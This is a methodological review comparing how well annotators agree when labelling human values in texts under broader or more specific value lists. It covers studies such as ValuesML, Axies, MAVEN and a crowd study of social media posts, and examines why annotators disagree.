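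Going from 19 values to ten raises alpha by only about 0.03 on average across the nine languages, but by 0.060 when the languages are pooled, which is more than in any single language. This couldn't happen if the pooled alpha were a weighted average of the language alphas with the same weights for 19 values and ten. The pooled alphas probably depend partly on differences between languages in how common each value is, because pooling changes the expected disagreement. The results for individual languages are therefore a better guide to the effect of using fewer values.

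Differences between languages are much larger than the effect of grouping. With ten values, alpha is 0.33 higher in Greek than in German, about 12 times the average rise from grouping. Only Greek passes Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 at both levels, while French passes it only with ten values. Each language had its own annotators and texts, so the higher Greek alpha could reflect closer agreement among the experts or clearer passages to label. Team size doesn't explain the gap, since the Dutch team had only four annotators and one of the lowest alphas.

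### What the experts' alpha leaves out

The ValuesML alpha measures whether two experts chose the same value for a passage that both had marked, not whether they marked the same passages. Suppose two experts each mark ten passages in an article and have only four in common. If they choose the same value for all four, alpha is 1.00, even though each marked six passages that the other didn't.

Now suppose they choose the same value for only two of the four passages they both marked. If chance agreement is 10%, alpha is (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.44. If the researchers counted every passage that either expert marked, only two of each expert's ten marks would match the other's in both passage and value. F1 would then be 0.20, and kappa would be close to that if each value was rare. The same annotations can therefore give 0.44 or about 0.20, depending on whether missed passages count. Kiesel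 and colleagues' 0.49 does count missed values, because every worker answered every question.

Comparing only overlapping passages also leaves out the long stretches of text in which nobody saw a value, so these can't raise the ValuesML alpha the way texts without values raise a pooled kappa. The experts' results with PABAK were similar to those with Cohen's kappa, as expected if there were few items that both annotators left blank. The language teams had also selected articles likely to express values, because random news articles often contain none. This made annotation more efficient, but the ValuesML agreement figures don't measure how well experts would find values in a random sample of news.

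Two annotators may also choose different values because they marked slightly different wording. In an article about a shortage of American school bus drivers, one expert marked a clause about getting more qualified drivers to take children to school and labelled it "universalism: concern". Another marked a longer passage, which also mentioned driving tests critical to safety, and labelled it "security: societal". The passages overlap enough that the two labels count as a disagreement.

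After annotation, 21 curators reviewed the labels. The project automatically accepted annotations when experts independently chose the same passage and value and agreed on whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. When the experts differed, a curator could use the guidelines and earlier decisions to choose one of the labels, change the boundaries of the passage or discard the annotation. Language teams also compared similar passages across languages and discussed those with different labels. Fifteen of the curators had also worked as annotators, and other curators reviewed their annotations.

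The alphas measure agreement before this review. The final labels are probably more consistent, because curators applied shared rules to cases that annotators had handled differently, but another team of curators might not reproduce them. Measuring their reliability would require a second team to review the same annotations independently. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curation may favour consistent interpretations over the variety in the original annotations.

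### Which results can be compared

The table also includes *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, whose annotators chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each text.

| Study | Text type | Values | Annotators | Question asked | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | Short arguments | 54 | 3 crowd workers per text | Does this value justify the argument? (yes/no for each) | Mean label-wise alpha | 0.49 |
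| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Arguments from more sources | 54 | 3 crowd workers per text | Same | None in main text | – |
| Homayounirad and colleagues | Arguments from the same project | 8 of 20 categories | 4 crowd workers | Same, then rolled up | Label-wise Fleiss' kappa | Fair to substantial |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | News and manifestos | 19 | Usually 2 experts per text | Which passages express a value, and which value? | Alpha on overlapping passages | 0.486 |
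| Scharfbillig and colleagues | Same | 10 | Same | Same, then rolled up | Same | 0.546 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Short Russian texts | 10 | 2 of 12 per text | Which value is most prominent? | Kappa | 0.582 |

Only the two ValuesML rows directly show the effect of broader categories, because they use the same annotations and the same coefficient. Agreement is slightly higher with ten values than with 19. The ValuesML result for ten values is fairly close in design to the Russian study, since in both cases two people mostly choose one main value for a piece of text, and the coefficients are similar (0.546 and 0.582). But the Russian annotators received the same texts, while the ValuesML experts chose their own passages, so the difference of 0.036 is weak evidence about either group.

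The 54-value and 19-value results don't show that a longer list doesn't reduce agreement, because the studies differ in their texts, annotators and questions, and in whether missed values count. The verbal grades for the 20 categories come from the same annotation project as the mean of 0.49, but comparing the two can't measure the effect of grouping values into broader categories, because the grades cover only the most common categories and four of the workers.

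None of these studies reports agreement for Schwartz's four higher-order groups. The small rise in ValuesML is a poor basis for predicting it, because merging 19 values into ten combines only closely related ones. Using the four groups would also remove confusions between values such as security and conformity, but not the disagreement about the bus drivers, where one value belongs to self-transcendence and the other to conservation. Without new annotations, researchers could calculate a kappa for each of the 54 values, the 20 categories and the four groups from the crowd workers' individual answers, which Homayounirad and colleagues had access to. The workers and arguments would then be the same at every level.

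## Do annotators agree more under broader or more specific value lists?

In comparisons between value lists, broader categories don't consistently raise or lower agreement. In the most direct test, Liscio and colleagues had crowd workers label the same opinions with either Schwartz's ten values or a list written for the subject, and workers agreed more when using the subject-specific lists. But the highest kappas come from *MAVEN*, whose six categories, such as peace and development, are very broad.

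### Lists written for one subject

Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, a method for building a list of values from people's opinions on one subject. They used two collections of reasons Dutch citizens gave for preferring certain policies. One had 59,461 opinions on relaxing COVID-19 measures, and the other had 3,221 on one municipality's future energy policy.

Four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers formed two groups of three, and each group wrote a list of values for each subject. Members first worked alone with a program that showed them one opinion at a time, choosing opinions as different as possible from those the group had already seen and from the values the person had already listed. They named the value they saw behind an opinion, added keywords, and stopped when new opinions no longer changed their list, usually after a little over an hour.

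The three members then merged their lists in a meeting of just under two hours. The program presented pairs of values, starting with the most similar, and the group decided whether to merge them, reword them or leave them unchanged. Finally, they gave each value a short goal. The goal for "economic prosperity", for example, is being able to afford what you need. The two COVID-19 lists have 11 and 9 values, and the two energy lists have 14 and 13.

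To test the lists, the researchers recruited crowd workers and kept the 72 who passed the attention checks. Each worker used only one list to label 20 to 30 opinions, choosing one or more values for each opinion or marking it as expressing none. The test covered 100 opinions per subject, and for each list, three workers labelled every opinion.

The researchers then computed Fleiss' kappa for every value. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was "poor", and only two values reached "fair" (above about 0.20). Many subject-specific values reached "fair", and some reached "substantial". The difference was statistically significant for both COVID-19 (*p* = 0.02) and energy (*p* = 0.03). The published effect sizes, 0.43 and 0.39, mean that a randomly chosen subject-specific value would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Schwartz value about 70% of the time.

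These *p*-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The test treats each value's kappa as a separate observation, but the same ten workers applied all ten Schwartz values to the opinions on a subject, so a few careless workers could have lowered all ten kappas at once. The difference appeared for both subjects, which is reassuring because each had its own workers.

Agreement was low with every list, even the subject-specific ones. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the inherent difficulty of labelling values, especially for untrained workers, and cite the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of 35,000 tweets labelled for moral sentiment.

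### What else differed between the lists

Workers agreed less when they used Schwartz's list than when they used the energy lists, even though the energy lists are longer. The number of values therefore can't explain the lower agreement.

Unclear definitions don't seem to explain the lower agreement on Schwartz's values either. Before labelling any opinions, workers rated Schwartz's values as clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 values. They also rated how easily they could tell pairs of values apart. About 11% of Schwartz pairs scored below the middle of the scale, compared with 14% of COVID-19 pairs and 23% of energy pairs, although the differences between the lists were not statistically significant.

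Subject-specific values fit the texts better, and workers marked them significantly more often. The higher frequency alone could raise kappa, since the same rate of disagreement lowers kappa more when a value is rare. Some values were so rare that the researchers considered their agreement hard to evaluate.

The subject-specific lists are also closer to the wording of the opinions. The keywords for "mental health" include "loneliness", and one citizen wrote that loneliness and isolation kill more people than the coronavirus. The keywords for "economic prosperity" include "economy", and another citizen wrote that somebody has to keep the economy going. Workers could sometimes choose the right value just by matching words. This makes labels more reliable, but they may miss opinions that express the same value in other words.

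Some of the subject-specific values are no narrower than Schwartz's. Landscape preservation is clearly narrower than universalism, but the lists also include fairness, freedom and autonomy. Two policy experts rated fairness, which comes from one of the COVID-19 lists, as relevant to energy policy too. The lists therefore differ in how well they fit the subject as much as in how broad they are.

Researchers also can't get Schwartz's values by merging the subject-specific ones. Liscio and colleagues compared which opinions workers had marked with each value and found that the two kinds of list overlapped only weakly. In the energy opinions, self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several subject-specific values, while stimulation and tradition barely overlapped with any.

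Subject-specific lists also make projects harder to compare, because even groups that worked from the same collection of opinions wrote different lists. For energy, one group listed "fairness", while the other listed the similar values "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". Every value in one list overlapped to some extent with a value in the other, but a researcher couldn't use the two lists to directly compare how often citizens express fairness.

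### Sixty-seven values in parliamentary speeches

A long list of specific values can also produce very low agreement. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes a small exercise in which researchers looked for values in parliamentary speeches about AI. Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists lacked values the researchers needed, such as privacy and trustworthiness, so they compiled a list of 67. They took 20 speeches from each of seven language groups, kept only the sentences that mentioned AI, and asked colleagues to label each text with up to three values.

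Only the Finnish and Slovenian texts had more than one annotator, so the agreement figures cover 40 texts. The researchers calculated a weighted Cohen's kappa for multiple labels, Krippendorff's alpha and the Jaccard index. Cohen's kappa for the Finnish texts was above 0.2, or "fair", and all the other results were "poor"; Pretnar Žagar calls them "abysmal".

One explanation in the article for the low agreement is the length of the list. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three of 67 values, so two annotators choosing at random would match exactly only 0.002% of the time. This helps explain why exact matches are rare, but not why kappa was low, since kappa corrects for chance. A long list lowers kappa only if it makes annotators confuse or overlook more values.

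Some confusion of this kind was likely, because the list contained both compassion and empathy. Merging those two would turn some disagreements into agreements. But Pretnar Žagar also describes disagreements that shorter lists wouldn't remove. One annotator assigned no value to 7 of 20 texts, while another found values in most of those seven, so they would have disagreed even if the list's only entry had been "any value".

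Annotators also disagreed about whose values to record. In one British speech, Olukemi Badenoch said that many members of parliament saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, and asked them to think of people who, like her, hate driving. An annotator could record the values behind her position, such as convenience and progress, or those of the members she was answering, such as autonomy and safety. Broader categories wouldn't settle which to choose.

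### A few broad categories

Annotators can also disagree often when they have only a few categories to choose from. In *Exploring Morality in Argumentation*, Kobbe and colleagues (2020) labelled arguments with the moral foundations and attributed their annotators' disagreement to vague categories. The list of foundations is short, but annotators still have to decide what counts as fairness or purity. This explanation is plausible, though testing it would require labelling the same arguments with more narrowly defined categories.

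Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, interviewed 14 scientists about research misconduct before and after a year of discussions about values in science. Three researchers coded the interviews for individual values and for three broad types of moral reasoning, based on personal gain, established rules or ideals that a society shares. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.53 for the individual values and about 0.39 for the broad types.

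The coders agreed less when they had only three categories to choose from, but these categories describe the reasoning behind a value rather than group the individual values together. A scientist might want to help a graduate student because it advances the scientist's own career, because the university requires it, or because everyone deserves a fair chance, and coders had to judge which type of reason applied. This extra judgment could explain the lower kappa just as well as the breadth of the categories could.

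*MAVEN* shows that annotators can agree closely on broad categories. One of its six categories, Peace, covers relations between countries, family life, online security and a person's inner calm. Its eight annotators reached kappas of 0.757 to 0.878 on 600 items, even though Fleiss' kappa counted a difference between "supports" and "strongly supports" as a full disagreement.

Annotators also had detailed criteria for applying these broad categories, each of which has 12 indicators with short definitions. "Family peace", for instance, means that a family has no violence or oppression and its members communicate as equals. Annotators could give a category a positive or negative score only if at least one of its indicators had a score in the same direction.

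The annotators were also unusually well prepared. All eight had trained on the scoring rules, and six were domain experts, apparently the same panel that had developed the indicators. They had also already reviewed the benchmark from which the 600 items came. Three vision-language models, which process images as well as text, had generated initial scores for all 1,157 benchmark items. The annotators checked these scores, discussed difficult cases and changed 15.6% of the scores for the six categories.

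For the agreement study, the annotators scored the 600 items independently and without seeing the models' labels, but they may have remembered some of the items and the group's decisions about them. The high kappas show that this team could apply its rules consistently, but a new team with the same rules might agree less.

The models agreed with each other much less than the people did, although they had received the same scoring rules and the definitions of all 72 indicators. Fleiss' kappa among the three models averaged 0.288 over the six categories, compared with 0.817 among the eight people. Even when a single model scored the same items three times, the kappa between its runs was at most 0.605. The models may have been worse at applying the rules, so this doesn't prove that discussion raised agreement among the people. But both groups used the same categories, so breadth alone doesn't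 determine the level of agreement.

All three models gave the same score for 84.3% of the indicators but for only 46.8% of the broad categories. This doesn't show that specific labels are easier to agree on, because the percentages are not corrected for chance and most indicators don't apply to a given item. In a published example, only 7 of the 72 apply. If each model picked 65 of the 72 indicators at random and scored them zero, all three would give a zero about 74% of the time. The indicators also have only three possible scores, while the categories have five.

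### Merging specific labels or applying broad ones

Broad categories could make agreement easier because annotators have fewer values to remember and confuse. They could also make it harder, because a broad value is often further from the wording of the text. For example, annotators with a more specific list would probably label the opinion that somebody has to keep the economy going as "economic prosperity". With Schwartz's ten values, they might choose security, because a stable economy protects people, or power, because it covers wealth.

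Both effects can occur, depending on how researchers obtain the broad labels. Merging specific labels into broader ones can remove confusions between related values without asking annotators for a more distant inference. Scharfbillig and colleagues merged labels this way, and alpha rose from 0.486 with 19 values to 0.546 with ten.

The crowd workers who used Schwartz's values in the test of Axies applied the ten broad values themselves, so their low agreement is compatible with that rise. Their low agreement also makes the rise poor evidence of how well annotators would agree if they worked with ten values from the start.

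Psychological research suggests why people who understand a broad value in the same way may still apply it differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe Gregory Maio's theory that values are abstract categories that people connect with particular actions, events and policies, which researchers call "instantiations". People in many countries value environmental protection, for example, but Hanel and colleagues found that they connect it with different actions, such as saving water in Brazil and recycling in the United Kingdom.

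Similarly, political groups often have much the same values but can disagree about whether a policy is humanitarian or harmful. Two annotators could therefore accept the same definition of universalism but disagree about whether a speech in favour of the policy expresses it.

This would explain why crowd workers found Schwartz's values clear but applied them inconsistently. They knew what security means in general, but had to decide which opinions about COVID-19 counted as examples of it. A subject-specific list settles some of these cases in advance, for instance by giving loneliness as a keyword for mental health. The indicators in *MAVEN* do the same for much broader categories. If this is right, annotators benefit mainly from being able to look up what counts as an instance of a value, and a narrow category is only one way to provide this.

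The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The research on instances is about which actions people associate with their values, and annotators may set those associations aside when they follow guidelines. Detailed guidelines can also raise agreement by imposing one group's idea of what counts as expressing a value. If the guidelines listed recycling but not saving water as a sign of concern for nature, annotators might agree closely but leave out many texts that Brazilian readers would include.

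### How much of the difference comes from breadth?

The studies differ in much more than how broad their categories are.

| Study | Categories | Annotators | Texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretnar Žagar | 67 values | Colleagues | Sentences about AI from speeches | Poor, with one "fair" result |
| Liscio and colleagues | 9 to 14 subject-specific values | Crowd workers | Citizens' opinions | Many values fair, some substantial |
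| Liscio and colleagues | Schwartz's 10 values | Crowd workers | Same opinions | Poor on average |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | Schwartz's 10 values, rolled up from 19 | Experts | Passages from news and manifestos | Alpha 0.546 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Schwartz's 10 values | Annotators with a reference guide | Short texts with one main value | Kappa 0.582 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Individual values | Three researchers | Interviews with scientists | Kappa about 0.53 |
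| Garcia and colleagues | 3 types of moral reasoning | Three researchers | Same interviews | Kappa about 0.39 |
| *MAVEN* | 6 societal values with 72 indicators | Eight trained annotators | Images with text | Kappa 0.757 to 0.878 |

Three of the rows use Schwartz's ten values, and their agreement ranges from poor to nearly 0.6. The texts probably account for part of this range. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two language models had already chosen the same main value for each text, and at least one of the two human annotators chose that value for 95% of the texts, so one value seems to have stood out in most of them. The opinions about COVID-19 and energy came from citizens who were explaining policy choices and had no reason to express one value clearly.

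The tasks also differed. Annotators of the Russian texts had to choose exactly one value, while the crowd workers could choose several or none, so workers who saw the same main value in an opinion could still disagree about whether to add another. The experts' alpha covers only passages that both experts marked.

Training and expertise probably affect agreement too, but seem unlikely to explain the largest differences alone. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier research in which alpha was only about 0.10 higher among experts than among other annotators. That is still more than the 0.06 rise from merging values, so a difference of 0.10 between two datasets could reflect who labelled the texts, even if one list also has broader categories.

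Having fewer categories does not ensure higher agreement. The energy lists are longer than Schwartz's but gave higher agreement, and the three types of moral reasoning gave lower agreement than a more detailed set of values. A shorter list may still raise agreement when the texts, instructions and annotators stay the same, particularly if the longer list contains near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy.

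The case for specific lists is also limited. The test of Axies is good evidence that untrained workers apply values more consistently when the list fits the subject. It is weaker evidence that narrower values are the reason, since the lists also had values that applied more often and keywords close to the wording of the opinions. *MAVEN* shows that annotators can reach high agreement on broad categories when they have detailed criteria and a lot of preparation, but not how much each contributed.

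A better test would keep the subject and wording the same and change only the breadth of the categories. One group of workers could label the energy opinions with "landscape preservation" and "sustainability" as separate values, while another group used a single value that combined both definitions and all the keywords. Researchers could merge the first group's labels into one value and compare agreement between the two groups. If workers agreed less when they applied the combined value directly, the broader question would be the likely cause.

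## Why do annotators disagree about values?

A low kappa shows that annotators gave different answers, but not why. Suppose two people rate a post about the northern lights, and only one marks humility. One of them may have clicked the wrong box. The guidelines may be unclear about whether awe at nature counts as humility. The post may support both answers, so that either person could have given the other's answer on another day. Or the two may have a lasting difference: one may see humility in most posts of this kind and the other in hardly any. More careful annotators would make fewer mistakes and better guidelines would clear up misunderstandings, but neither would necessarily change how people interpret the posts.

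### Four sources of disagreement and how to detect them

| Source | What happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | An annotator overlooks a value or clicks the wrong box | The same person labels a text again and changes the answer, on texts of all kinds |
| Unclear guidelines | Annotators understand the task or a value differently | Disagreement falls after retraining with a clearer rule |
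| Several readings | The text gives good grounds for more than one answer | Disagreement is concentrated on particular texts and survives retraining |
| Stable differences | People who understand the task read texts in their own consistent way | Facts about a person, or their earlier labels, predict their labels on new texts |

Repeat labelling is the most direct way to find out how much disagreement comes from slips. Let *w* be the share of yes/no questions on which people change their own answer when they see a text again, and *D* the share on which two people disagree. If everyone has a settled answer to each question and departs from it only through random slips, *D* equals *w* + *d*(1 − 2*w*), where *d* is the share of questions on which two people's settled answers differ. Therefore

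*d* = (*D* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*)

The crowd workers in Kiesel and colleagues' study disagreed on roughly 8% of questions. If they would have changed 1% of their own answers when asked again, their settled answers (the ones they would give without slips) differed on 7.1% of questions, and slips explain little of the disagreement. If they would have changed 5%, their settled answers differed on only 3.3%, and slips explain most of it. Kappa would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

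Annotators may remember their earlier labels, so a repeat test works best when they label the same texts again after several weeks, mixed in among new ones. A label may change because the annotator made a slip or because they noticed a second reading of the text. Slips should be scattered across all kinds of texts, so changes concentrated in a few texts are more likely to come from second readings.

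The spread of answers on each text gives a similar clue without repeat labelling. If six people each have a 10% chance of making a mistake on a question, they will split three against three on only about 1.5% of texts. Many more even splits would suggest that those texts have several readings or that a gap in the guidelines affects them. This test needs more than three annotators per text, because three can only split two against one, which could be a single mistake or a real division of opinion.

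A rise in agreement after retraining is harder to interpret. If researchers told annotators to mark humility whenever a post mentions nature, agreement would rise, but this wouldn't prove that anyone had misunderstood humility before. Asking annotators for their reasons also helps. Someone who withdraws a label when asked to explain it probably made a slip, while someone who defends it with a different definition has found a problem in the guidelines. Homayounirad and colleagues cite earlier projects that separated errors from real differences by having crowd workers discuss contested items or by checking whether annotators' explanations were valid.

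### A thousand readers of social media posts

Epstein and colleagues collected their posts from the feeds of 281 X users. They used the language model GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand and to flag those likely to express each value, so they could include more examples of rare values. In the main study, 1,079 people in the United States each rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. The raters scored 19 values from 0 to 6. They worked down a tree from broad groups to specific values, starting with whether a post emphasised outcomes for oneself or for others.

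Participants first practised on four invented posts that plainly expressed certain values, and had to answer correctly before continuing. They then took a screening test on four more posts, which covered only two values, self-directed action and face. Two correct answers were enough to pass. If these were yes/no judgments, someone who guessed at random would have passed 69% of the time, so the test mainly removed people who had badly misunderstood the task.

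For each post, the researchers compared how two people had ranked the 19 values, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.201. It rose to 0.260 when they compared one person with the rounded average of everyone else who had rated the post. Averaging cancels out both slips and stable individual differences, so the rise suggests that people share a reading to some extent, but it can't explain why individuals depart from it.

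Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure gives only a lower bound on agreement. Two people might each mark one value in a post, one choosing caring and the other the neighbouring value, dependability. They would give the same rating to 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation would be slightly below zero. If both rate every value zero, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave such pairs out. They therefore advise using the correlations only for comparisons, such as whether people agree more with each other than with a model.

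The measure can also overstate agreement, because it doesn't correct for chance. Participants generally rated caring much higher than personal security. If two people followed these averages for every post without reading it, their ratings would still correlate positively. So 0.201 isn't a strict lower bound on agreement beyond chance, and readers can't compare it directly with a kappa.

### Which values divided readers most?

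For each value, the researchers also measured how far each person's rating was from the mean of the others' ratings. Caring and humility drew the most disagreement, and personal security the least. The table shows the three values with the most disagreement and the three with the least, along with each value's average rating on posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for that value.

| Value | Average distance from the others' mean | Average rating |
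|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Resources | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Ranking all 19 values by disagreement gives almost the same order as ranking them by average rating, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the two rankings, calculated from the published figures. Personal security probably drew little disagreement because hardly anyone saw it, so nearly all ratings were zero. Calling it the least subjective value would be misleading, because the people who did see it seem to have seen it in different posts. The average distance can't be more than twice the average rating, and it would reach that limit if no two people saw personal security in the same post. The actual distance is close to the limit.

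Unclear guidelines may have affected the ratings for humility. For the other 18 values, participants gave significantly higher ratings to posts that GPT-4o had flagged for the value than to other posts. For humility, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.43 and 1.35. Either GPT-4o was poor at recognising humility or participants did not share an idea of what it was. The study defined humility as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, but the tree placed it in a group that participants chose mainly when a post showed concern for other people. Participants who opened this group because a post was kind then had to decide whether it was also humble. The researchers could test this explanation by giving humility its own branch and a fuller definition.

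Some participants explained their ratings, and their explanations for two posts show how a text can support several readings. One post was about a magnetic storm reaching Earth. A participant saw care for others, because the author was passing on useful information. Another found the northern lights "a good reminder of the beauty of earth" and saw humility and appreciation of nature. In the other post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant saw dependability and caring, because the player was grateful to someone who had supported him. Another saw achievement, writing "It is about his success."

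Each participant had a sensible reason, so neither pair of answers looks like a mistake. But the tree may have made the disagreement about the teacher larger. A reader who marked only outcomes for others would never have reached the question about achievement, so one early choice could change several ratings. The researchers picked these posts as illustrations, so the examples don't show what share of disagreements are of this kind.

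### Do people see the values they hold?

People who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post for 8 of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. They also found some political differences. For instance, Republicans were more likely to see humility, hedonism and nature. Age made a difference only for interpersonal conformity.

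These links are evidence of stable differences between people, because slips and ambiguous posts alone wouldn't make people's labels depend on their own values. But with 32,370 sets of ratings, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the links don't show that projection explains much of the disagreement. The links are also missing for caring, humility and dependability, the three values with the largest differences between people. The finding is compatible with the screening by Park and colleagues, which used texts that made one value obvious.

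A person's answers about other posts are probably better evidence of how they will rate a post than their stated values are. Participants also answered 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post, and these answers helped a model predict the same person's ratings of other posts. Random mistakes on one post would not help predict ratings of another, so people must have been consistent to some degree.

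The annotators didn't fall into a few clear camps, though. To choose the calibration questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and looked for recurring patterns in their disagreements. It took 25 patterns, out of a possible 50 for a group that size, to account for 86% of the variation. If liberals and conservatives, for example, had read the posts in two distinct ways, one or two patterns would have accounted for most of the variation. The many smaller patterns could be individual ways of reading or random slips, and telling them apart would require repeat ratings.

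Some stable differences between annotators have little to do with their values. In the exercise Pretnar Žagar describes, the annotator who assigned no value to 7 of 20 speeches may just have wanted stronger evidence before assigning one. This habit would make the annotator's labels predictable, but clearer guidelines might remove it.

### Predicting which arguments divide annotators

Homayounirad and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which arguments annotators will disagree about. They used the same four crowd workers and eight categories as in their kappa calculation, and counted an argument as divisive for a category if the workers disagreed. In one approach, they trained models to predict directly whether an argument was divisive. In the other, they trained models to predict each worker's labels, and predicted disagreement wherever those labels differed.

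The direct approach worked much better. Its best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The models that imitated individual workers reached only 0.25 to 0.36.

If disagreement is predictable from an argument's text, random slips can't be the only cause. Arguments that have several readings, or that the guidelines don't cover, would produce this pattern. Slips could also contribute if workers make more of them on long or complicated arguments. The result seems to conflict with that of Epstein and colleagues, who noticed no general features of language or context in the posts that divided people, although they did not train a model to detect them.

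However, the F1 of 0.80 may overstate how well the model performs. For the direct approach, the researchers balanced the number of divisive and non-divisive arguments by adding machine-made paraphrases of the smaller group. Random guessing had a precision of about 0.5, which suggests the test data were balanced too. If so, a model could do well partly by recognising paraphrases. This would fit the finding that the best model did better on categories with less disagreement, which needed more paraphrases. Homayounirad and colleagues offer another explanation, that models may learn the simple cases and miss subtle ones in the more divisive categories. Testing the models only on original arguments would help show whether the paraphrases raised the score.

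The other approach's poor results don't rule out stable differences. To predict a disagreement, the models have to predict several workers' labels correctly, and an error in any one label can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The researchers also couldn't balance the data for this approach, so its scores aren't directly comparable with 0.80 or with the random baseline.

### Five students and fifty opinions

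In a much smaller study, agreement on values was hardly better than chance. For *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five computer science students label 50 opinions from a survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The students labelled sentiment, emotion, argument and topic as well as values, which they chose from Kiesel and colleagues' list of 54. The researchers grouped these values into 20 categories before calculating agreement.

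| What the students labelled | Agreement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.514 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Argument | 0.245 | Pairwise F1 |
| Sentiment | 0.17 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Values | 0.014 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Emotion | 0.004 | Fleiss' kappa |

The students agreed fairly well about the topics of the same opinions, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain the kappa for values. They may still have made more mistakes when choosing from 54 values. The instructions probably also added to the disagreement, because the researchers reminded the students that their judgments were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. Most projects ask annotators to apply shared definitions instead.

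How kappa was calculated may also matter. The students could choose several emotions and several values per opinion, and these were the two kinds of label with kappas near zero. Dobrinoiu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted Fleiss' kappa to multiple choices. If they counted each combination of labels as a separate category, two students who shared two values out of three would count as disagreeing completely. A separate kappa for each category would show whether agreement was really that low.

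The researchers then tested whether a student's other labels could help a language model predict the values that student saw. The model's average F1 rose from 0.217 with no information about the student to 0.351 with all four kinds of SEAT label for the opinion in question and nine similar ones. The labels of the student who knew most about value theory were the easiest to predict, with an F1 of 0.444.

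This result could mean that people read texts in a consistent way of their own, but it could also arise because a label such as "energy independence" gives the model information about the opinion itself, which could help it predict anyone's values. The study compared prompts that contained a student's SEAT labels with prompts that had none. It would have been better to compare them with prompts that contained another student's labels, because only an advantage for the student's own labels would show a stable personal difference.

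Dobrinoiu and colleagues chose this kind of information because demographic facts had worked poorly in earlier research on other labelling tasks. In one case, adding annotators' demographics to a model didn't significantly improve its predictions of their labels. People of the same age and gender can read texts differently, so finding no effect of age or gender doesn't show that annotators have no stable differences.

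### How much does expertise help?

Experts' agreement is only about 0.10 to 0.11 higher in alpha than lay annotators', according to 2023 research by Milkova and colleagues, cited by Scharfbillig and colleagues. The difference should be much larger if lay annotators disagree mainly because they don't understand the values.

A gain of 0.10 removes disagreement equal to a tenth of that expected by chance. The experts in ValuesML had an alpha of 0.486 for 19 values, so they still disagreed about half as much as expected by chance. If expertise helped them by a similar amount, the remaining disagreement was about five times what expertise had removed. Lack of expertise is therefore unlikely to be the main source of disagreement about Schwartz's values.

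Experts know the definitions better, but their higher agreement could also come from working more carefully or from having learned to read texts in similar ways through the same academic training. Experts can also make mistakes and work from incomplete guidelines, so their remaining disagreement may not be due to ambiguous texts.

The flashcards that Scharfbillig and colleagues used to train their annotators provide better evidence of ambiguity. The project team and the leaders of the language groups compared their own labels for each example sentence and discussed the differences. If they couldn't find a clear answer, they revised the sentence or dropped it. People who knew the theory well therefore still disagreed about some sentences after discussing them, so slips and simple misunderstandings are unlikely explanations. Dropping such sentences made the training clearer, but annotators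 would still meet similar ones in real news articles.

### Is disagreement a fault or a finding?

Researchers who take a measurement view treat low agreement as a sign of a poor instrument. On this view, a value label should record something about the text. If replacing one trained annotator with another often changes the label, it partly records who labeled the text, and later users of the dataset can't separate the annotator's influence from the text's. Labels that annotators can't reproduce also can't be accurate, because when two people give opposite answers to the same yes/no question about a text, at least one of them is wrong.

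Defenders of this view can add that a team with vague definitions and tired workers could excuse any low kappa as a difference in perspective. The well-prepared annotators of *MAVEN* agreed closely even on very broad categories, so low agreement elsewhere may mean only that researchers stopped improving their guidelines too early.

Perspectivism is the view that differences between annotators can be information to keep, not only error to remove. The strongest argument for it is that whether a post expresses humility depends partly on the reader, so two people can give opposite answers without either being wrong. Similarly, an opinion poll can be reliable when voters disagree with each other, but not when the same voter gives a different answer every day. A project can raise agreement by making all annotators follow one rule, but its labels then reflect the rule rather than what readers see.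 If a third of readers consistently see humility in a post, a majority label of "no" misrepresents them.

Perspectivists can accept that some disagreement comes from slips and unclear guidelines, and that researchers should reduce both. They object to treating all remaining disagreement the same way, and some prefer to store the share of annotators who chose a label rather than reduce their answers to a single yes or no. Disagreement can also be useful. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that moderators of public debates could ask follow-up questions about arguments that participants are likely to read differently.

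The right view depends partly on what the labels are for. Scharfbillig and colleagues wanted to know which values a text expresses according to Schwartz's theory, so it made sense to train annotators towards shared answers and have curators settle disputes. A developer who wants to rank a feed by the values each user sees in it needs to know how users' judgments differ.

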